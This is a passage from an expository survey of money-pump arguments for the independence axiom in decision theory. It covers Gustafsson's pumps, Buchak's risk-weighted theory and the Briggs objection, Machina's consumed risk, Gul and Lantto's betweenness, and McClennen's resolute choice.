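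The top version forbids Allais preferences directly. The bottom one is the independence axiom in the form that the standard proof of expected utility theory uses. The other two forbid only a reversal of preference, so they allow someone to prefer X to Y but be indifferent between them once each comes with the same chance of Z.

To show that this gap matters, Gustafsson invented a deliberately implausible rule called Cancelling Utility Theory. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. Someone who follows this rule prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if a coin toss will give them a cancelling outcome on tails, they don't care whether heads gives them a good outcome or a neutral one, since both lotteries have a value of zero. Their preferences are complete,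 transitive and continuous, and neither pump works on them, but they don't maximize expected utility. Ruling out Allais preferences therefore removes the best-known objection to independence without proving the axiom.

The stronger dominance principle extends the argument to an agent who prefers X to Y but is indifferent once each is mixed with Z. Under this principle, making one part of a lottery worse and leaving the rest alone must make the whole lottery worse. Suppose X is made worse, but so slightly that the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing X is now worse than before, so by transitivity the agent prefers the mixture containing Y. Mixing with Z now fully reverses the agent's preference, so the pump on Hammond's tree applies. The additional premises are mild for someone who already ranks all lotteries, but a critic who rejects completeness can block the proof at this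 step.

### Why independence needs chance events

The oldest money pump, which Norman Dalkey invented in 1955, targets cyclic preferences. Dalkey had helped make the independence condition explicit a few years earlier. For example, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth may be able to taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one, and prefer less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They then prefer one lump to two and two to three, but three to one.

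In the standard pump, this person starts with one lump, trades it for three, trades three for two, and then pays to get back to one. A sophisticated agent stops after the first trade because it foresees that accepting two lumps would lead it to pay for one, and it would rather keep three. Gustafsson and Włodek Rabinowicz responded with a pump in which the chance to pay comes first. The agent has one lump and can pay a small fee to end the trading. If it refuses, it can trade for two lumps, and if it refuses again, it can trade for three. It would take three at the last offer. Foreseeing this, it would take two at the offer before, so it pays the fee at the start to keep the one lump it already had.

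This argument shares most of its premises with the coin-toss pump, but it needs neither equiprobable dominance nor a chance event. The argument for independence does need a chance event, because Allais preferences contain no cycle. A person with these preferences can rank the four lotteries L1, L2, L4, L3, from best to worst. If an exploiter offered only trades among whole lotteries, a sophisticated agent with this ranking would end up with the best one available. The agent can be exploited when chance settles part of a lottery and the agent has to choose again among what is left.

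The pumps for independence therefore need a broader separability assumption. An agent with cyclic preferences has to ignore only the offers it has turned down, while an agent with Allais preferences must also ignore prizes that chance has ruled out. Someone could reject this additional requirement and still think cyclic preferences are irrational. The possible losses also differ. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend their pump until the agent pays more than $1M to keep what it had, provided its cyclic preferences persist when every option is made slightly better. In the coin-toss pump, the opening fee has to stay below what the agent would pay for the later swaps.

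The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed that agents with cyclic preferences might protect themselves from money pumps by avoiding any step that could rationally lead to a result they would not pick if all the results were on offer at once. Someone who follows this rule refuses to pay for the one lump, because having it free is better. Gustafsson answers that refusing is still irrational, by the same argument he uses to support reasoning back from the end. Ahmed's rule would not help in the coin-toss pump anyway, because the agent must either pay $1 or refuse, and both lead to something worse than the original holding.

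### Giving up ordering instead

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, recommended that those who think expected utility theory too strict keep independence and give up ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Most theorists who wanted to accommodate the Allais and Ellsberg choices had dropped independence. Seidenfeld argued that dropping it makes an agent incoherent when it decides in stages. The main alternative was the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which drops ordering.

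According to *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Seidenfeld's argument depends on how one models a later choice between branches the agent finds equally good. The person who is indifferent between the million and G but prefers L4 to L3 illustrates the problem. Once the 11% chance has come up, the two prizes seem equally good, so it should make no difference which one that chance leads to. Before the draw, though, the person does care. Someone who cannot rank the two prizes avoids this conflict, because being unable to compare things is different from finding them equally good. For example, a person torn between an apple and an orange usually stays torn if a penny is added to the apple.

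Gustafsson denies that giving up completeness is safe. A person who cannot compare A with B may trade A for B, and later trade B for a slightly worse version of A. Her preferences permit both trades but don't require them, whereas the agent with Allais preferences loses money by acting on strict preferences at every step. That difference gives some support to Seidenfeld's view that dropping independence is worse than dropping completeness. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that an argument of this kind could establish completeness, but he had changed his mind by the time he wrote his book.

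Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, derived the independence and ordering axioms from different restrictions on choice in sequential problems. A person can therefore accept the case for one axiom but not for the other.

### Buchak and Briggs on what an agent can choose

Lara Buchak keeps ordering and gives up independence. In her theory, one starts with the utility of a lottery's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, one adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r reflects the person's attitude to risk. Expected utility theory is the special case r(p) = p. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, discusses a cautious agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². If nothing, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, Rhoda's values are:

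- L1: 1
- L2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- L3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

Rhoda has Allais preferences. Offered just a sure million or G, she values G at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and takes it.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs uses this pattern against Buchak. Rhoda is about to choose between L1 and L2. Someone offers her a small gift of money if she first agrees to hear whether the draw falls in the 11% part, where the two lotteries differ. Rhoda foresees that if the draw falls there, she will choose G over the million, so listening amounts to taking L2 plus the gift. She prefers plain L1, so she turns down the offer. Yet she could have listened, stuck with the million and had L1 plus the gift, which is better than plain L1 in every state.

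Buchak agrees that it is irrational to follow one course of action when another that is better in every state is available. But she denies that "L1 plus the gift" was available to a sophisticated Rhoda, because at the start Rhoda can only choose whether to listen and cannot make her later self take the million. Briggs replies that Rhoda can take each step, listening now and choosing the million later, and that a course of action can be available to someone even if she cannot choose all of it at any single moment.

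Buchak argues that this reply undermines the reason for being sophisticated. A sophisticated agent treats its later choices as fixed, much as it would treat another person's choices. Suppose two people with Rhoda's preferences shared the problem, one deciding whether to listen and the other making the later choice. Both would prefer L1 plus the gift to what they get, but neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Most game theorists would call this result unfortunate without calling either person irrational. Buchak says the same is true of Rhoda if one regards a person as a series of selves who each decide for themselves.

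Gustafsson rejects comparisons of this kind. In the usual examples, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players do badly because they want different things, whereas an agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences and should be able to coordinate. Buchak can answer that Rhoda's later self knows something her earlier self did not. But an expected utility maximizer also learns things, and learning never puts its earlier and later selves in conflict like this. Rhoda's conflict comes from how she weighs risks, and Gustafsson objects to the preferences that result, whatever one thinks of her first choice. He also points out that someone with cyclic preferences could make the same excuse, that keeping the one lump for free was never available. Buchak's theory doesn't allow cycles, so she would need some other reason to condemn them.

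Johanna Thoma objects that the argument relies on two aims, neither of which supports both of its steps. Reasoning back from the end makes sense if the agent aims at each moment to get what it then likes best. Condemning the overall result makes sense if the agent aims to do well by the preferences it had at the start over the options then open. Thoma argues that these aims conflict for an agent who violates independence. Gustafsson accepts the conflict and treats it as evidence against the agent, since the aims never conflict for someone who maximizes expected utility. That answer works only against those who already think a rational agent must satisfy both aims.

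Buchak and Briggs agree that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice, and also thinks it irrational to end up with a result that is worse in every state, must reject Buchak's theory. Buchak thinks these two ideas fit together badly. She suggests that if a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack, it may be better to adopt the best plan at the start and carry it out.

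## How Machina and McClennen keep Allais preferences, and the replies

### Risk that has already been borne

Around 1990, the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen each argued that a person with Allais preferences can make the best plan, keep to it and lose nothing. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that a risk can still matter after a person has run it, whereas Raiffa thought that the orange balls no longer mattered once a white ball was drawn. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks the risk is gone because the person has "consumed" or "borne" it, but that this doesn't make it irrelevant. In the same way, someone choosing dinner may reasonably consider what they had for lunch.

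On this view the person at 9:05 still ranks whole lotteries, including the branch that the draw ruled out. Let V be the value the person gives to a whole lottery. The comparisons are then:

- If Q was $1M: V(89% $1M, 11% $1M) against V(89% $1M, 11% G). These are L1 and L2, so the person takes the million.
- If Q was nothing: V(89% nothing, 11% $1M) against V(89% nothing, 11% G). These are L3 and L4, so the person takes G.

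Both choices match what the person announced at 8:55, and nobody can charge a fee for a change of mind.

Machina distinguishes four kinds of agent. The table shows how each acts in the urn problem, assuming all four would pick G over a sure million if offered only those two.

| Agent | Q was $1M | Q was nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximizer | plans G, takes G | plans G, takes G |
| Naive, with Allais preferences | plans the million, takes G | plans G, takes G |
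| Sophisticated, with Allais preferences | plans G, takes G | plans G, takes G |
| Machina's agent, with Allais preferences | plans the million, takes the million | plans G, takes G |

The sophisticated agent behaves like the expected utility maximizer here, although it would still choose L1 over L2 if it could take either lottery as a whole. Only Machina's agent keeps its Allais preferences through the draw.

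Ranking whole lotteries also protects the agent from the pump built on Raiffa's coin toss. In that pump the exploiter offers, for $2, to swap L3 for L4 after heads or L2 for L1 after tails. An agent that keeps both sides of the coin in view has four plans to compare. The last column gives their values for Rhoda, the cautious agent from Buchak's theory, leaving out the fees:

| Plan | $5M | $1M | Nothing | Value |
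|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.3050 |
| Swap only after heads | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 0.3070 |
| Swap only after tails | – | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.3080 |
| Swap after either | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.3050 |

Swapping whichever way the coin lands costs $2 and leaves the odds where they started, so Machina's agent never plans it. Rhoda would turn down the exploiter's first offer, which is to cancel the swaps for $1. She would then keep L3 after heads and pay $2 for L1 after tails. That $2 buys odds she prefers and could not have had for free, so this is not a money pump. But after heads she must keep L3, even though she would pay for L4 if there had never been a coin toss.

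### Is the pump circular?

Machina also objects to the pump because it assumes separability after the toss. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote his complaint that this assumption is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that people with such preferences reject.

He supports the complaint by splitting independence into two parts. Under the first, a chance of X is better than an equal chance of Y, with the rest of the lottery the same, only if X is better than Y outright. Under the second, if replacing G with a sure million improves one lottery, it also improves any other lottery that contains G at the same odds. The Allais choices violate the second part, since the replacement improves L2 but makes L4 worse. Raiffa asks the person to agree, after the draw, that the replacement is good or bad whatever Q was, but he gives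 no new reason to accept this to someone who denied it about whole lotteries.

This doesn't make the pump circular for everyone, because a person can reject separability when choosing among whole lotteries and accept it once a draw is over. Naive and sophisticated agents both do this, and the experiments on choices before and after a draw suggest that many people do too. The pump gives them a reason to reconsider. If someone rejects separability at both times, Raiffa needs a separate argument that the draw makes the other branch irrelevant.

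### The mother and the treat

Machina's best-known example of a past risk that still matters is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good results to be just as good as each of them. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. If the first toss no longer counted, she would have to agree, and she would face the same request after every toss.

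Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a good must go to either Robbie or Bobbie. They explain the preference for a coin toss by supposing that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If that chance were worth 0.6 of the good, a toss would give the two men a total of 1.2, while giving the good directly to one of them would yield 1. They argue that someone who values chances in this way need not depart from their plans.

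A defender of independence can accept all this and say that "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her", so the mother violates no principle. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes this finely or to give up the principle she appears to violate. The example does show that a sensible person may let a past chance event affect what she does now. But the mother does so because of what she owes her son, and the person drawing from Raiffa's urn has no such obligation. Gul and Lantto likewise suggest that the case is about fairness with a prize that can't be divided, and may have less to do with rational choice under uncertainty.

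### A weaker condition and betweenness

Gul and Lantto find Machina's complaint about separability compelling, but they use his idea of consumed risk to limit when past risks can matter. If a past risk matters because the person gained or lost by it, it should not matter when they did neither. Suppose someone reaches a later choice where the lottery they liked best at the start is still on offer, and every other option was also available at the start. They have no cause for disappointment or elation, so that lottery should still be a right choice. Gul and Lantto call this condition weak consequentialism.

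They assume a person whose choices in every decision tree follow one complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. The ranking has no sudden jumps, and it always places better odds of better prizes higher. Such a person satisfies weak consequentialism if and only if their preferences satisfy betweenness, which means that when two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is as good as either. Independence implies betweenness, but not vice versa.

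The mother fails this test. She liked an even toss best and could still have one after her daughter wins, yet she is right to refuse it. Rhoda fails it too. She finds a sure million exactly as good as a 70.7% chance of $5M, because she values the million at 1 and the gamble at 0.707² × 2 = 1. But if a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, she has an 85.4% chance of at least a million and a 35.4% chance of five million, and she values this at only 0.854² + 0.354², or about 0.85.

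Some people with Allais preferences pass. Consider a rule that multiplies the probability of winning nothing by 10, rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one, and then averages the utilities. This rule satisfies betweenness. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 1.5 for $5M, it gives:

- L1: 1
- L2: (0.15 + 0.89) / 1.09 ≈ 0.954
- L3: 0.11 / 9.01 ≈ 0.0122
- L4: 0.15 / 9.10 ≈ 0.0165

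L1 ranks above L2, and L4 ranks above L3. Someone persuaded by weak consequentialism therefore has a reason to give up Rhoda's way of weighing risks, but can keep Allais preferences. They must still let Q affect the choice at 9:05.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2013) takes a different approach to reconciling the two, for choices with unknown odds. Hill argues that dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies a person actually envisages and plans for, rather than those a theorist might pick. On that reading, dynamic consistency and separability are compatible with preferences that violate expected utility theory. This helps less against a money pump, because there the agent knows every draw and offer in advance.

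### McClennen's resolute agent

Machina's agent carries out its plan because, given the whole lottery, it still prefers to. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) also allows for an agent that would rather do something else when the time comes. If that agent is resolute, it adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out anyway.

Lotito illustrates the difference with an example of Hammond's that involves no chance. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Abstaining is second best, and addiction is worst. But once the person has started, they will prefer to continue. A naive agent becomes an addict, a sophisticated one abstains, and a resolute one takes the drug and then stops. Many readers will doubt that anyone can just resolve to stop, but in the Allais case the agent has no craving to resist and only has to turn down a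 trade.

McClennen's justification is practical. He asked those who defend ordering and independence to show that violating these axioms costs an agent something by its own standards. He took Hammond's argument apart into separate conditions, showed that together they imply both axioms, and looked for the condition an agent could best do without. At any later point, he observed, an agent can judge its remaining options in three ways:

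- as they look from that point;
- by whether they continue a plan it accepted at the start;
- as if the remaining problem were brand new.

An agent with Allais preferences may plan one choice but prefer another when it treats the remaining decision as a new problem, so it has to give up either dynamic consistency or separability. McClennen gives up separability because keeping it costs the agent money. In the coin-toss pump, the sophisticated agent pays $1 for what it already holds, while the resolute agent avoids this payment.

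Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent because their agents act alike, and notes that Machina himself listed resolute choice among the antecedents of his approach. But Machina's justification applies only where chance has ruled out a possible outcome, while McClennen's would also protect the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences, who could resolve to refuse every trade and keep the one lump of sugar. If such resolve is an adequate defense, no money pump can discredit any preferences, which is a stronger conclusion than most defenders of Allais preferences want.

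Resolute choice is also demanding. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, judges ways of choosing by whether they are rational and whether people can work them out and follow them. She finds that sophisticated choice is fairly easy to live by but can leave the agent with a plan it likes less, while resolute choice secures the better plan but is harder to carry out. A person must also decide which past risks to count. Every risk since birth is far too much to track, and a person who starts counting at 8:55 needs a reason for starting then.

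### What a resolute agent wants when it acts

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what the resolute agent prefers when it carries out its plan. One possibility is that it acts against its own preference. At 9:05, all things considered, it would rather have G, but it takes the million because that was the plan. Gustafsson calls this irrational because an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, so nothing else could justify overriding them. A defender can say that the plan still serves the agent, since without it the agent would have paid a dollar at the start. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan. Once the coin has landed, the agent can abandon the plan by accepting a swap it prefers, and doing so no longer means losing that dollar.

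This is a serious objection to McClennen, but Machina has a better answer to it. His agent would choose G over the million in a new problem, but at 9:05, having missed a prize of a million, it prefers the million. Anyone who insists that its "real" preference is the one it would have in a new problem is assuming separability again.

Gustafsson also considers an agent that changes its preferences when it adopts a plan, so that it later wants to carry the plan out. He answers that if an agent must replace its preferences to escape exploitation, the original ones look irrational: "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." Changing one's preferences would also be an extra option at the start, which the original problem doesn't include. If it did, one could attach a penalty large enough to make that option unattractive. He says the same of the idea that adopting a plan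 makes it impossible to depart from it, and adds that people can plainly still break their plans.

In the urn problem, an agent accused of giving up its Allais preferences has a good reply. Those preferences rank L1 to L4 but don't include a ranking of the million and G on their own, so the agent can change its preference between those two prizes and keep its Allais preferences. This reply fails for the coin toss, where Rhoda has to keep L3 when someone offers her L4. If she keeps it because she has come to prefer L3, she has given up one of her Allais preferences.

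The remaining possibility is that the agent cares about keeping its plans, and so prefers "a million, as planned" to "a million, after breaking my plan". Gustafsson asks why anyone should care about this once the reasons for the plan no longer hold, since having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. An agent that cares, for its own sake, about not having been pumped is basing its choice on a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this limits what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

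That limit is open to dispute. Many people want to be the sort of person who does what they set out to do, and it is hard to see why this is less rational than wanting five million dollars. But this defense has the same drawback as the appeal to disappointment, because an agent that cares about following through on its plans no longer violates independence.

Gustafsson objects less to the milder policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. Someone who is indifferent between the million and G, or cannot compare them, could follow this policy in the urn problem without acting against any preference. He objects only to the claim that departing from the plan in such a case is irrational. The policy doesn't stop the coin-toss pump, because the agent strictly prefers each swap.

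### The exchange on LessWrong

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses ergodicity economics to defend resolute choice. This program, led by Ole Peters, evaluates a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow over a long run of such gambles, not by the average of the possible results. In the debate under the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated agents can be pumped, which the essay had denied, and that it had not addressed Gustafsson's choice between acting against one's preferences and changing them. The author conceded the first point but replied to the second that an agent that wants the best growth over its whole path wants the same thing at every step, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them.

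That is Machina's answer in another form, and several commenters doubted that the growth-seeking agent was a good example of it. One observed that expected utility maximizers also stick to their original plans, so doing so doesn't show that an agent rejects separability. Another pointed out that when winnings compound, maximizing growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which satisfies independence. The author answered that the two rules differ when gains simply add up, because under ergodicity economics the agent should then ignore risk. The critic replied that a logarithmic maximizer also comes close to ignoring risk over many small bets, and that ignoring it on a large bet risks ruin. In any case, if the agent converts money into growth in the same way for all four lotteries, it is averaging fixed numbers and so can't favor both L1 and L4.

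The most damaging comment concerned the essay's explanation of the Allais choices, which is that a large guaranteed sum on the other branch lets a person take more risk. People with Allais preferences do the reverse: they take the safe million when the other 89% pays a million, and they gamble when it pays nothing. Allais's own explanation, that people value certainty, does not have this problem.

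The same commenter argued that anyone who violates separability passes up an option they prefer and could still get. The essay quotes an opposing 2022 comment from Scott Garrabrant, a decision theory researcher. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that people who observe something stop caring about the possible worlds in which it went differently, and he thinks this assumption is a mistake.

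Both sides accept that nothing a person does at 9:05 can change what an orange ball would have paid. They disagree about whether a branch may still count in the remaining choice once the person knows it did not happen. Gustafsson holds that a branch the person can no longer reach is irrelevant to what it is rational to do. Machina can reply that the person had no influence over Q at 8:55 either, but could still reasonably take it into account when making the announcement.
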